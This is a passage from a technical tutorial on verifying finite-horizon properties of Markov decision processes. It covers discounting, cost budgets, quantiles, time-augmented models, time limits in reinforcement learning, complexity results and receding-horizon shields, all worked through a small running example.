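A discount factor d can be read as a random horizon. Suppose that after every step, counting stops for good with probability 1 − d. The reward of step i then counts with probability dⁱ, so the expected total equals the discounted sum. For d = 0.9, counting lasts ten steps on average. However, a fixed horizon of ten gives the first ten steps full weight and later steps none, while discounting gives later steps about 35% of the total weight.

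Discounted cost and undiscounted cost over k steps can therefore rank policies differently. With d = 0.7 and no horizon, "always safe" has a discounted cost of about 5.81 and "always risky" has one of 6.20, so an agent trained to minimise discounted cost would prefer the safe method. Over ten undiscounted steps, however, the safe method has an average cost of 11.53, compared with 8 for the risky one. The rankings differ because the heavy discount gives almost no weight to the cost of later attempts.

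Discounted totals are also awkward as specifications. A limit of 9 on average spending is easy to interpret, but a discounted cost of 8.90 is not an amount that anyone spends. Even if an agent was trained with a discount, a verifier can compute the undiscounted C≤k of its finished policy, because the calculation does not depend on how the policy was trained.

### Positive and negative rewards

PRISM requires rewards to be non-negative for every property except instantaneous reward. This makes sense when the number of steps is unlimited, because a total that mixes gains and losses may not be well defined. If an agent alternately gains 1 and loses 1 forever, its running total never settles, and if its total gains and total losses are both infinite, their difference is undefined. With non-negative rewards, the running total never decreases, so it either approaches a limit or grows to infinity.

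Neither problem can arise over k steps, because a sum of k finite numbers is finite whatever their signs. The recursion works unchanged. PRISM's restriction still applies to C≤k, but there are workarounds.

In *Negative reward*, Mark (2017) wanted to model heating and cooling, and Parker suggested putting the gains and losses into two separate reward structures, computing both expectations and subtracting one from the other. He proposed this for a Markov chain with reward accumulated until a target is reached, and warned that both parts must be finite, which they always are with a finite horizon.

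When the policy is not yet fixed, subtracting the lowest expected cost from the highest expected payment can overstate the best net gain. Suppose that success in the running example brings a payment of 20. Over four steps, the highest expected payment is 0.60 × 20 = 12 and the lowest expected cost is 8, a difference of 4. No policy achieves both. The policy with an expected payment of 12 has an expected cost of 9.8, and its net gain of 2.2 is the best possible.

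Adding a constant to the reward of every step does work for an open policy. In this example, "go" has a net reward of −2, a safe attempt +3 on average and a risky one +4. Adding 2 to every step, including those spent in Success and Failure, removes the negative reward and raises every policy's four-step total by exactly 8. The tool then finds a maximum of 10.2, and subtracting 8 gives 2.2. The method depends on the fixed horizon, because if reward were accumulated until a target was reached, the added constant would favour policies that take longer to reach it.

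### The distribution behind the average

Over ten steps "always safe" costs 11.53 on average, but no single run costs that amount:

| Total cost in ten steps | Probability |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4000 |
| 10 | 0.2400 |
| 15 | 0.1440 |
| 20 | 0.0864 |
| 25 | 0.1296 |

Nearly two thirds of safe runs cost 10 or less. But the first four attempts all return to Start with probability 0.6⁴ = 0.1296, and the agent then incurs the cost of a fifth. "Always risky" costs exactly 8 every time. Both policies would meet a requirement that the average cost be at most 12, although about one safe run in eight costs more than 24.

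*Robust Probabilistic Model Checking with Continuous Reward Domains* (2025) also argues that an expected value can represent a system poorly if its outcomes are widely spread, skewed or clustered around several values. It proposes requirements on the reward distribution itself, such as a minimum probability of obtaining a reward above some level.

Some features of the distribution are almost as easy to compute as the mean. Marthe and colleagues note that the variance and the other moments have backward recursions of their own. For the expected square of the total cost, mₖ(s), under a deterministic policy that takes action a in state s with k steps left, it is

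mₖ(s) = r(s, a)² + 2 · r(s, a) · Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · cₖ₋₁(s′) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · mₖ₋₁(s′).

The formula for the expected square comes from squaring the sum of the current cost and the future cost. It also uses the expected cost cₖ₋₁, so the verifier computes the expected cost and the expected square together. For "always safe" over ten steps, the expected square is 181.96. Subtracting the square of the mean gives a variance of about 49 and a standard deviation of about 7. The standard deviation also affects how many sampled runs a tester needs to estimate the average.

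There is no known recursion of this kind for quantiles, such as the median, or for the conditional value at risk, which is the average over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes. For "always safe", the average over the worst tenth is 25. A verifier can instead compute the whole distribution of total cost backwards from the last step, shifting it by the cost of each step and averaging over the next states. This takes little computation in the running example, where only five totals are possible in ten steps, but in general the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the horizon.

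The usual remedy is to keep only N representative values per state and action after each round. Marthe and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error that grows with the square of the horizon and is inversely proportional to N. When they tested this on a 70-step chain with a random reward of 0 or 1 at each step, keeping 1,000 values, the bound was only about twice the actual error.

Finding the best policy is harder than evaluating a given one. The same authors prove that dynamic programming, the general name for such recursions, can optimise exactly only the mean and a family of related measures:

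(1/λ) · log E[exp(λ · total)].

For costs, a positive λ gives extra weight to high-cost runs, and as λ approaches zero the measure approaches the ordinary mean. With λ = 0.1, "always safe" scores about 14.3 over ten steps, well above its mean of 11.53, while "always risky" still scores 8. Carrying the whole distribution through the recursion does not enlarge the family of measures it can optimize. For example, an agent trying to keep its total cost below a limit may have to act differently depending on the cost it has already accumulated, which the original states do not record.

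### Budgets and quantiles

Cost-bounded reachability is the probability that the agent reaches the target with an accumulated cost of at most B. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) gives the probability of reaching a goal before time or energy runs out as a typical application. This definition does not require a limit on the number of steps.

With a budget of 20, "always safe" can make four attempts, so it succeeds with probability 0.75 × (1 − 0.6⁴) = 0.6528. Other budgets give the following values.

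| Budget | Always safe | Always risky | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.300 |
| 10 | 0.480 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 15 | 0.588 | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| 20 | 0.653 | 0.500 | 0.660 |
| 25 | 0.692 | 0.500 | 0.696 |

The best policy for a budget of 20 makes two safe attempts and then a risky one, for a total cost of at most 18. It has to track the cost accumulated so far, and Volk and colleagues point out that such properties generally require policies with memory.

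An agent can stay within the budget and still fail. Over ten steps, "always safe" accumulates a cost of at most 20 with probability 0.8704, which includes a probability of 0.2176 that the agent has failed within that budget. Those failed runs would satisfy a specification that only bounds the cost.

Bounded reachability is the special case in which every step costs 1. Other costs let the modeller count something more natural than steps. Volk and colleagues analyse a board game in which players must collect 16 pieces of fruit before a raven arrives. Each round takes two steps, a throw of the die and a move. Their reward structure gives 1 to the throw and 0 to the move, so the query F{"rounds"}<=k bounds the number of rounds. They plot the best probability of winning for every k up to 40. The players collect at most one piece per round, so the probability is zero for fewer than 16 rounds. It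 never exceeds 0.6314, the best probability of winning with no limit on rounds.

A quantile query reverses the question by fixing the probability and asking for the smallest sufficient budget. Ummels and Baier (2013) studied this problem in *Computing Quantiles in Markov Reward Models* after colleagues working on operating systems told them it was the natural question in their field. One of their examples is finding the smallest initial energy supply that gives a service platform more than a 98% chance of completing all its tasks, even in the worst case.

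For "always safe", a success probability of at least 0.5 requires a budget of 15, and at least 0.7 requires 30. For 0.75 or more, the required budget is infinite, because the success probability stays below 0.75 at every budget. If the policy is left open, the required budget depends on whether it must suffice for some policy or for every policy. A budget of 8 lets some policy succeed with probability 0.5, since it covers one risky attempt. Guaranteeing 0.5 under every policy requires 18. With 17, an agent could make two safe attempts and then choose a risky one that exceeds its remaining budget, so its success probability would be 0.48.

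Budget questions are also harder to compute than averages. In *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, Haase and Kiefer (2014) proved that deciding whether the total cost in a Markov chain without cycles meets given limits with more than a stated probability is PP-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP. The difficulty comes mainly from large costs. For Markov chains with whole-number costs, Ummels and Baier give a method for computing quantiles whose running time grows only polynomially with the largest single cost, so it remains practical when costs are small numbers such as 2, 3 and 6.

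## Adding the step count to the state

With ten steps available, "always safe" succeeds in the running example with probability 0.692, and "always risky" with probability 0.5. The agent does better if it uses the safe method for its first four attempts and the risky method for the fifth, which is the last that fits into ten steps. The four safe attempts succeed with probability 0.6528. With probability 0.6⁴ = 0.1296, they all return the agent to Start, and the risky attempt then succeeds half the time. The total success probability is 0.6528 + 0.0648 = 0.7176, the maximum over all policies. Switching to the risky method on the fifth attempt raises the expected cost slightly, from 11.53 to 11.92.

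No memoryless policy achieves this. A memoryless policy has one free number, the probability q of taking the safe method in Choose. Each attempt then succeeds with probability 0.5 − 0.2q and returns to Start with probability 0.6q, so the probability of success within five attempts is

(0.5 − 0.2q) × (1 + 0.6q + (0.6q)² + (0.6q)³ + (0.6q)⁴).

This probability rises steadily as q goes from 0 to 1, so the best memoryless policy is "always safe", which succeeds with probability 0.692. If a specification requires success within ten steps with probability at least 0.7, an agent that counts steps can meet it, but one that acts on the current state alone cannot.

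Over four steps, a memoryless agent can partly make up for not counting steps by choosing between the methods at random each time. If it takes the safe method with probability 5/12, it succeeds with probability 0.521, compared with at most 0.50 for either method alone. Random choice sometimes produces the best order, safe first and risky second. An agent that counts steps can choose this order every time and succeeds with probability 0.60.

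### When to switch methods

Suppose the agent is in Choose, and let v be its probability of eventual success if a safe attempt returns it to Start. The safe method then gives 0.3 + 0.6v and the risky method gives 0.5, so the safe method is better when v is greater than 1/3. Over ten steps, the agent can be in Choose with nine, seven, five, three or one steps left:

| Steps left in Choose | Value of returning to Start (v) | Safe | Risky | Better method |
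|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.696 | 0.7176 | 0.50 | Safe |
| 7 | 0.66 | 0.696 | 0.50 | Safe |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.50 | Safe |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Safe |
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | Risky |

If the agent returns to Start with at least two steps left, it has time for a risky attempt, so v is at least 0.5. With fewer steps left, v is zero. The best rule is therefore to use the safe method when at least three steps are left and the risky method otherwise, whatever the horizon.

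An agent that minimises expected cost switches in the opposite direction. The risky method costs 6, and the safe method costs 3 plus 0.6 times the cost of continuing from Start, so the agent chooses the safe method when continuing costs less than 5. In Choose, this happens with one or two steps left, because the horizon cuts off most of the cost of another attempt. With three steps left the two methods cost the same, and with more than three the agent chooses the risky method.

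The step count can matter even when nothing is random. Forejt and colleagues give an example with three states, in which each step earns 1 in the first state, 2 in the second and nothing in the third. The agent can wait in the first state for any number of steps, but once it leaves, it spends one step in the second state and the rest in the third. Over three steps, its best plan is to wait once and then leave, earning 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. (Their tutorial gives this value as a minimum of 5, which does not match its diagram.) Leaving at once or never leaving earns 3. The best memoryless policy leaves with probability 1/2 at each step and earns 3.25 on average.

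### Building the time-augmented MDP

The recursions of the previous two sections keep track of the horizon outside the model. A modeller can instead put the step count into the state and obtain an ordinary MDP with no horizon. For an MDP with state set S and a horizon of k, the construction has three parts:

1. The states are all pairs (s, i), where s is an original state and i, from 0 to k, is the number of steps taken. The initial state is the original one paired with 0.
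2. When i is less than k, an action a leads from (s, i) to (s′, i + 1) with the original probability P(s′ | s, a), and earns the original reward.
3. In the final layer, where i = k, every state leads only to itself and earns nothing.

With a horizon of four, one path through the new model is (Start, 0), (Choose, 1), (Start, 2), (Choose, 3), (Success, 4). The two visits to Choose are now to different states, so a memoryless policy can take the safe method in (Choose, 1) and the risky method in (Choose, 3).

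Each bounded question about the original MDP has an unbounded counterpart:

| Question about the original MDP | Question about the time-augmented MDP |
|---|---|
| Does the agent reach T within k steps? | Does it ever reach a pair (s, i) with s in T? |
| Is the agent in T at step k? | Does it ever reach a pair (s, k) with s in T? |
| How much reward does it collect in k steps? | How much does it collect before reaching the final layer? |

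Every path reaches the final layer after exactly k steps, so the expected reward before reaching it is always finite. The convention of assigning infinite expected reward when the agent might miss the target therefore never applies. To compute the state reward at step k alone, Forejt and colleagues add one more layer, so that the agent collects that reward before the path ends.

The construction also proves that the best step-counting policy need not be random. Without a horizon, a deterministic memoryless policy is enough to maximise the probability of reaching a target, and the same holds for the reward questions in the table. On the time-augmented MDP, such a policy depends only on the pair (s, i), so it is a deterministic step-counting policy for the original MDP. Neither more memory nor randomisation can improve on it. The argument covers only one quantity at a time, so a specification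 with two thresholds may still require randomisation, as in the previous section's example.

If the original MDP has n states, the time-augmented one has n × (k + 1). The running example with a horizon of ten has 44 states, of which the agent can reach 29 from (Start, 0). All transitions before the final layer lead forward in time, so the only cycles are the loops in the final layer. A verifier can therefore solve the model in one pass from the last layer to the first, which is the same computation as the backward recursion.

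The two lists of values that the recursion keeps in memory correspond to two layers of this model. The policy takes more space. The best action in a state may differ from layer to layer, and the agent needs the best action for every layer, so the verifier records one for each state in each round. For a model with a million states and a horizon of 1,000, it holds two million values at a time but records a billion actions. The ACAS X look-up table has this form.

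Some policies compress well. In the running example, the threshold of three steps replaces the whole table. If the agent can rerun the computation before every move, it needs only the action for the current state and number of steps left.

### The verifier's clock and the agent's clock

The verifier uses the step count in the time-augmented MDP, but the agent doesn't need access to it. The "always safe" policy ignores the count, yet a verifier can still check the policy against a ten-step requirement. The verifier assigns the safe method to (Choose, 1), (Choose, 3) and every later copy of Choose, then computes the probability as 0.692. It can check a neural network whose inputs don't include the step count in the same way.

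The difference matters when a verifier searches for the best policy. For ten steps, the search returns a success probability of 0.7176, which an agent can achieve only if it knows how many steps are left. For other agents, this figure is only an upper bound. A tool that reports "yes, some policy succeeds with probability at least 0.7" would therefore mislead a developer whose agent doesn't know how many steps are left.

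Guarantees that cover every policy do not have this problem. The policies that can use the step count include those that ignore it, so if every policy that can use the count keeps the probability of failure below some limit, every policy that ignores it does too.

Finding the best policy without a clock is a harder kind of problem. The backward recursion chooses the action in each layer separately, but an agent without a clock must follow the same rule in every layer, so a change that helps in the last layer may hurt in the first. Such an agent faces a partially observable MDP, in which it sees only part of the state. This is why flipping a coin improved the memoryless agent's chances over four steps, although it could not help an agent that counts steps.

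An agent with memory can sometimes work out the step count. In the running example, an agent that stores its number of safe attempts can determine how many steps it has taken. It also needs the horizon, which it cannot determine by counting if the time limit varies from task to task.

### Time limits in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, developers commonly let an agent act for a fixed number of steps, then reset the environment. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) examines what happens when the agent's input omits the time remaining. Researchers in optimal control had long known that the best action over a finite horizon depends on time, and Harada had demonstrated this for reinforcement learning in 1997, but the designers of popular benchmarks had largely overlooked it.

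One of their test problems, Queue of Cars, resembles the running example. The agent is stuck behind a slow line of traffic, nine places from its exit. Staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving it forward and carries no risk. Overtaking has an 80% chance of moving it forward but a 10% chance of causing a collision, which ends the episode. With unlimited time, the agent should never overtake. With only nine steps left, it has a 0.2% chance of reaching the exit if it always stays in the queue and a 13% chance if it always overtakes. An agent that received the remaining time learned to overtake when it was running late. Agents without this information settled on a fixed mixture of the two actions for each position, and these mixtures varied with the random starting point of the training.

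Leaving the step count out of the state also disrupts learning. Many algorithms estimate the value of a state from the estimated value of the next one, much as the backward recursion does. When the time limit ends an episode, the algorithm counts no further reward. If the agent cannot tell the last step from an earlier one, it gets conflicting estimates for what looks like the same state and learns an average of them.

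Pardo and colleagues showed the effect on a small grid with two goals and episodes of three steps, in which each move carried a penalty of 1. The best plan was to go to the nearest goal if the agent could reach it in time, and otherwise to stay still. The agent without a clock always set off for the nearest goal, even when it could not arrive. The best policy did not need the time, since an agent could stay still in every cell too far from the goals. The error arose only during training, when the agent's value estimates for those cells wrongly included reward from the goals.

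The researchers then tested a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), on 19 simulated control tasks, most with a limit of 1,000 steps. They changed only the input, adding the remaining time as a number between −1 and 1. Performance and stability improved significantly on multiple tasks. The improvement was largest when the agent did not discount future rewards, where training without the remaining time often failed badly. In one task, a one-legged robot had to travel as far as possible. When its input included the remaining time, it learned to throw itself forward at the very end.

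Such a dive is useful only if the task really ends at the time limit. If developers impose time limits just to give the agent varied experience, Pardo and colleagues recommend leaving the step count out of the state. The algorithm should instead add the estimated value of each episode's last state to the total, as if the task continued. The one-legged robot, trained this way on episodes of 200 steps, learned to hop for at least a million steps.

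A learner can store time as part of the state, or it can keep the original states and index its values and policies by time, as *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does. The two are equivalent for exact tables, since either way a learner with horizon H needs H × |S| × |A| entries for its policy, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. But a full step count is not always necessary. *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) proves that adding a "scheduler state" turns environments whose rules change from phase to phase into ordinary MDPs. The scheduler state must determine the current rules and contain everything from the past that affects its own next value.

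A learner also needs more data if the transition probabilities can change from step to step, because it has to estimate a separate set for each step. According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the number of samples one standard method needs in this case grows with the fourth power of the horizon. For a discounted problem with fixed probabilities, it grows with the third power of the "effective horizon", 1/(1 − d) for a discount factor d. In the running example, the best action changes over time but the transition probabilities don't, so a learner can pool its observations from all steps.

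*Temporal Self-Imitation Learning* (2026) describes earlier work by Jia and Chen in which a robot arm's policy receives the remaining time as an input, so that an operator can speed the arm up or slow it down after training. *About Time* (2025) adds explicit timing constraints to reward machines, which are small automata that define when an agent earns a reward, and trains agents that learn when to delay an action.

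### Counting cost instead of steps

For a requirement with a budget, the useful counter is the cost so far. In the running example with a budget of 20, the agent still chooses between the two methods by the 1/3 rule, but v now depends on the money left. After one safe attempt and another "go", the agent has spent 7. A further safe attempt that returned it to Start would leave it with 10, enough for a risky attempt, so v is 0.5 and the safe method is better. After two safe attempts and a "go", it has spent 12. Another safe attempt that returned it to Start would leave it with 5, enough for only one more safe attempt, so v is 0.3. This is just below 1/3, so the agent should take the risky method. This policy gives the value of 0.660 in the earlier table of budgets.

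Steps and cost rise together in this example, so a step counter would work equally well. Haase and Kiefer give an example where it would not. The agent's first action costs 1 or 3 with equal probability. It then chooses between a fixed cost of 3 and a gamble that costs 1 or 6 with equal probability, and its budget is 5. After a first cost of 1, it should choose the fixed cost, for a total of 4. After a first cost of 3, the fixed cost would take it over budget, so it should gamble. This policy stays within budget with probability 3/4. The agent always chooses at the second step, so the step count doesn't help it decide, and any policy that ignores the cost so far stays within budget with probability only 1/2.

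The construction, called unfolding, is almost the same for cost as for time. Each state becomes a pair (s, c), where c is the cost so far, and an action with cost r adds r to c. One extra value of c can represent every amount above the budget, because the agent can never get back under it. With whole-number costs and a budget of B, the model grows by a factor of up to about B. Two separate budgets of 100 each, such as one for time and one for energy, would multiply the number of states by up to about 10,000.

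*Efficient Algorithms for Time- and Cost-Bounded Probabilistic Model Checking* (Hahn and Hartmanns, 2016) presents three ways to avoid unfolding. All of them assume that each transition costs 0 or 1. This still covers any whole-number costs, because a modeller can replace a transition of cost 3, for example, with a chain of three transitions of cost 1. A transition of cost 0 leaves a budget of b unchanged, and a transition of cost 1 reduces it to b − 1, so the values for b depend only on each other and on the values for b − 1. An algorithm can therefore start with a budget of 0 and work upwards on a single copy of the model.

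For each budget, modified value iteration fixes the value of every transition of cost 1 using the results for the previous budget, then runs ordinary unbounded value iteration over the zero-cost transitions. Because zero-cost transitions can form cycles, it cannot compute the values for a budget in a single pass, as backward recursion does for a step. The values for each budget are therefore approximate and subject to the same stopping problems as unbounded reachability.

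The second algorithm, policy enumeration, first simplifies the model, keeping only the initial state and the states the agent can enter through a transition of cost 1. From each of these, it enumerates the memoryless policies the agent could follow until its next transition of cost 1, and replaces each policy with a single direct transition. Every step of the simplified model then has a cost of exactly 1, so a budget of b becomes a horizon of b and the ordinary step-bounded recursion applies.

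State elimination produces a similar simplified model by removing states one at a time and connecting each one's predecessors directly to its successors, while preserving the agent's options. This avoids listing policies but can create a very large number of new transitions.

Hahn and Hartmanns tested the algorithms on five communication and coordination protocols, using a desktop computer with 16 GB of memory and a 30-minute limit. In one protocol, several computers compete for a shared line and wait for random periods after a clash. With seven computers and a budget of 229, unfolding increased the number of states from about 206,000 to 44.7 million, and building the unfolded model alone took 273 seconds. Building the original model took one second, and modified value iteration took another six. For the other four rows in the table below, the tool could not build the unfolded model within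 30 minutes.

| Protocol | States without unfolding | Modified value iteration | Policy enumeration | State elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random backoff, 7 computers | 0.2 million | 6 s, 0.1 GB | 11 s, 0.2 GB | 2 s, 0.4 GB |
| Random backoff, 9 computers | 4.6 million | 425 s, 1.7 GB | 974 s, 2.6 GB | 81 s, 6.6 GB |
| Collision detection, largest version | 2.7 million | 1,270 s, 0.6 GB | Over 30 min | 211 s, 3.8 GB |
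| Retransmission, largest version | 1.3 million | 50 s, 0.3 GB | Over 30 min | Out of memory |
| Randomised consensus, largest version | 2.3 million | Over 30 min | Over 30 min | 1,154 s, 13.4 GB |

The times cover the analysis but not model building. State elimination was usually the fastest when it fitted into memory. It did badly on the retransmission protocol, where in one version it increased the number of random outcomes in the model from about half a million to 154 million. Modified value iteration used the least memory throughout, since it adds nothing to the model.

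All three algorithms also produce the answer for every smaller budget along the way. A developer who asks about a budget of 229 gets a curve from 0 to 229, which shows how much each extra unit of budget improves the result. The developer can also use this curve to answer the quantile queries from the previous section.

### How hard the problem becomes with a long horizon

The running time of the backward recursion is proportional to the horizon, so it is exponential in the length of the input when the horizon is written in binary. A horizon of one million takes only 20 binary digits to write down but a million rounds to process, and each further digit doubles the number of rounds.

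Complexity theorists study the yes-or-no question of whether a given action is an optimal first step in a given MDP with a given horizon. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that this question is P-complete if the horizon is at most polynomial in the size of the model. A computer can then answer it in polynomial time, but it is among the hardest problems of that kind, so parallel computing is unlikely to speed it up dramatically. Their paper left open whether a better method could skip most of the rounds when the horizon is much longer.

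Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues proved in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (2018) that no such method exists for MDPs in general. When the horizon is written in binary, the problem is EXPTIME-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time and provably has no polynomial-time algorithm. The result holds for total reward, for reaching a target within k steps and for being in the target at exactly step k.

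The recursion stores only two layers of values, but it can still use a lot of memory because the values themselves can become very long. If a probability halves at every step, writing it exactly after a million steps takes a million binary digits. For a single fixed policy, known techniques avoid this problem by never writing the numbers out in full. They do not work when the algorithm must also take a maximum over actions, because they offer no direct way to compare two numbers. In the running example, the optimal step-counting policy has a short description, the three-step threshold, that leads to a small Markov chain. Balaji and colleagues showed that such a description cannot exist in general unless PSPACE and EXPTIME, two complexity classes that most theorists believe to be different, are the same.

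Their proof shows that an MDP with a long horizon can imitate any computer program that runs for exponential time. It proceeds through several translations:

1. Store the program's memory in the digits of a few very large whole numbers. Each step of the program becomes a short series of additions, subtractions and comparisons.
2. Replace each comparison with an expression that uses maximum and minimum, and then remove the subtractions by adding an offset to all the numbers. What remains is a short list of instructions that use only addition and maximum, and the computation repeats this list many times.
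3. Turn each number into a state of an MDP. A maximum becomes a choice between two actions, and a sum becomes a random move to one of two states with probability 1/2 each.

For example, the instruction "replace x with the larger of x + y and y + y" becomes a state x with two actions. One leads to x or y with equal probability, and the other always leads to y. One round of the backward recursion carries out the instruction but halves the result. After n rounds, the probability of being in the target equals the stored number divided by 2ⁿ. Since all the numbers are divided by the same factor, their order is unchanged, and one can tell from the best first action whether the program has halted.

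Budgets written in binary cause similar difficulties. Haase and Kiefer studied the problem of deciding whether some policy can satisfy given limits on total cost with at least a given probability. They proved that it is PSPACE-complete for MDPs without cycles, even with a single upper limit, and EXPTIME-complete for MDPs with cycles when the requirements may combine several limits.

These theorems concern exact answers in the worst case over all MDPs. Balaji and colleagues left open the complexity of the question closest to a specification, whether some policy achieves a given expected reward. Requirements that must hold with probability 1 can be much easier to check. Deciding whether an agent can reach its target within k steps with probability 1 takes only polynomial time, even when k is written in binary. If the agent can guarantee arrival by some deadline, it can do so within as many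 steps as there are states, so longer horizons need no extra computation. This bound does not apply when the agent must be in the target at exactly step k with probability 1, and that problem is PSPACE-complete.

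## Choosing the horizon, and what a bounded guarantee leaves out

The horizon is part of the specification because changing it can change which of two policies is better. In the running example, "always risky" is more likely than "always safe" to succeed within two or four steps, but "always safe" is more likely to succeed from six steps on. At six steps, its success probability is 0.588, compared with 0.50 for "always risky". A developer who compared the two over four steps would therefore choose the wrong policy for a task that allows six.

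Ideally, the task sets the horizon. But *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (2023) points out that in control engineering, "horizon" can mean either the length of a whole mission or the window over which a controller predicts before picking its next action. A prediction window may be much shorter than the mission, and a guarantee over it covers only the next few steps.

A bounded guarantee can mislead someone who takes it as evidence about later steps. The agent may finish its k steps in a state where failure is unavoidable, or it may take a risky action shortly before the deadline. If the agent runs many times, even a small risk per run adds up.

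### Failure just beyond the horizon

Every policy in the running example is certain to avoid Failure for one step from Start, because "go" cannot fail. "Always risky" then fails at the second step with probability 0.5.

A failure can also become unavoidable well before it occurs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) gives the example of a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but is moving too fast and is too close to stop in time. Suppose the car travels at 20 metres per second, can slow by 5 metres per second every second, and is 35 metres from the pedestrian. It needs 40 metres to stop, so it hits the pedestrian after about 2.6 seconds even under full braking. With one-second steps, its probability of avoiding a collision is 1 over two steps and 0 over three.

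Thomas and colleagues call such a state irrecoverable, meaning that it is not itself a failure but every sequence of actions from it leads to one. They assume that failure always follows within some fixed number of steps, H\*. For this car, four steps are enough, because it can stop in four. An agent that checks each possible next state over H\* further steps can therefore recognise every irrecoverable state before entering it.

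The objection thus applies only to horizons that are too short, but H\* is usually unknown. In a random environment, H\* may not exist, because an unavoidable failure can take any number of steps to occur.

### Gambling near the deadline

Pardo and colleagues built a minimal example of end-of-horizon behaviour called the Last Moment problem. The agent can wait, which earns nothing, or jump, which earns 1, but after jumping it is trapped and loses 1 at every further step. Over T steps, the best policy is to wait T − 1 steps and then jump, for a total of 1. If the run continues for ten more steps, the total is −9. Their one-legged robot, which learned to dive forward as its time ran out, would also fall if the simulation continued.

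In the running example, switching to the risky method on the last attempt raises the probability of success within ten steps from 0.692 to 0.7176, but it also raises the probability of failure from 0.231 to 0.282. If the deadline is real and an unfinished task is as bad as a failed one, switching is the right choice. If the verifier chose ten steps for convenience, switching is a mistake, because an agent that kept using the safe method would eventually succeed with probability 0.75. A developer who considers failure worse than an unfinished task can add a second requirement, such as a failure probability of at most 0.25 within ten steps, which the "always safe" policy meets and the switching policy does not.

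This problem comes from optimising a policy over a short horizon. Verifying a finished policy over ten steps does not change how it behaves, and an agent that cannot tell how many steps are left cannot delay a risky action until the last one.

### Small risks over many episodes

Suppose an agent fails with probability 0.001 in each episode, independently of the others. The probability of at least one failure in n episodes is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 0.095 for 100 episodes and 0.63 for 1,000. Keeping this probability below 0.01 over 1,000 episodes requires a failure probability of about 1 in 100,000 per episode.

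The figure of 0.63 assumes that episodes fail independently. If all failures had a single cause that was present either in every episode or in none, the probability of at least one failure would still be 0.001. If no two episodes could both fail, it would be 1. The expected number of failures is 1 in all three cases. Without knowing how failures are related, a verifier can rely only on the union bound, under which the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities.

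That bound can be very loose when applied to the steps of a single run. Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, consider a mission of N steps in which the state at each step is safe with probability at least s. The union bound gives

P(safe throughout) ≥ 1 − N(1 − s).

Guaranteeing 0.9 over 1,000 steps in this way requires s to be at least 0.9999. But an agent in a failure state at one step is often still in one at the next, so the sum counts the same failure repeatedly. Under "always safe", the probabilities of being in Failure at steps one to four are 0, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.16. These add up to 0.36, although the probability of failing within four steps is 0.16.

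Wang and Gros therefore prefer to constrain the probability of staying safe over the whole mission. A modeller can do the same for repeated episodes by treating a deployment as one long run, with each reset as another transition, and choosing a horizon that covers all of it.

### Ending where the agent can stay safe

One remedy for failures beyond the horizon is a condition on the state the agent reaches. Let C be a set of safe states in each of which some action keeps the agent in C with probability 1. Such a set is called invariant. If the agent uses those actions once it arrives, then

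P(safe forever) ≥ P(safe U≤k C).

The right-hand side is a bounded until probability, which the backward recursion can compute. For the car, C could contain the states in which it is parked off the road. If the agent can stay safe after reaching C with probability at least q, rather than with certainty, the right-hand side is multiplied by q.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) illustrates the idea with a cart that balances a pole. Two runs start within the permitted limits but outside the invariant set. A backup policy brings the cart back into the set in one run but fails to keep it within the permitted limits in the other.

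In the running example, Success is an invariant set for the requirement to avoid Failure. Under "always safe", the two kinds of bounded requirement give these values:

| Horizon | Reaches Success | Avoids Failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.900 |
| 4 | 0.480 | 0.840 |
| 6 | 0.588 | 0.804 |
| 10 | 0.692 | 0.769 |
| Unlimited | 0.750 | 0.750 |

Bounded safety overestimates the probability of never failing at every finite horizon, whereas the probability of meeting the requirement to reach the invariant set can err only on the cautious side, by being too low.

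For some systems, every guarantee of permanent safety depends on an invariant set, which is a set of states that the system never leaves under any possible disturbance. In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) study systems with continuous dynamics, a closed and bounded safe region, and independent disturbances that can fall anywhere in a known bounded range. They prove that the system has a positive probability of staying safe forever from some starting state if and only if the safe region contains an invariant set. Without one, eventual failure is certain from every state. Their method first finds an invariant set, for which it needs only the range of the disturbances, and then bounds the probability of reaching it safely within a finite horizon.

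If no invariant set is known, a nested requirement offers a weaker assurance. The earlier PCTL example asks the agent to reach, with probability 1, a state from which the next 100 steps are safe with probability above 0.99. However, it permits accidents on the way and any amount of risk after those 100 steps. A stricter version is

P≥p [G≤k (P≥0.99 [G≤100 safe])].

Here, the probability must be at least p that every state in the first k steps has a 0.99 chance of being followed by 100 safe steps. The agent then stays safe for k + 100 steps with probability at least 0.99p. In the car example, the 0.99 requirement fails as soon as the car can no longer stop in time.

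### Checking again at every step

An agent can also repeat a bounded check as it acts, each time over the next h steps. Engineers call this a receding horizon, because the end of the window moves forward with the agent. A program that blocks actions on the basis of such checks is called a shield. The one in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) normally permits action a in state s if

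Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · vₕ₋₁(s′) ≥ 1 − θ,

where vₕ₋₁(s′) is the highest probability, over all policies, of staying safe for another h − 1 steps. If no action passes, the shield permits only those close to the safest one available.

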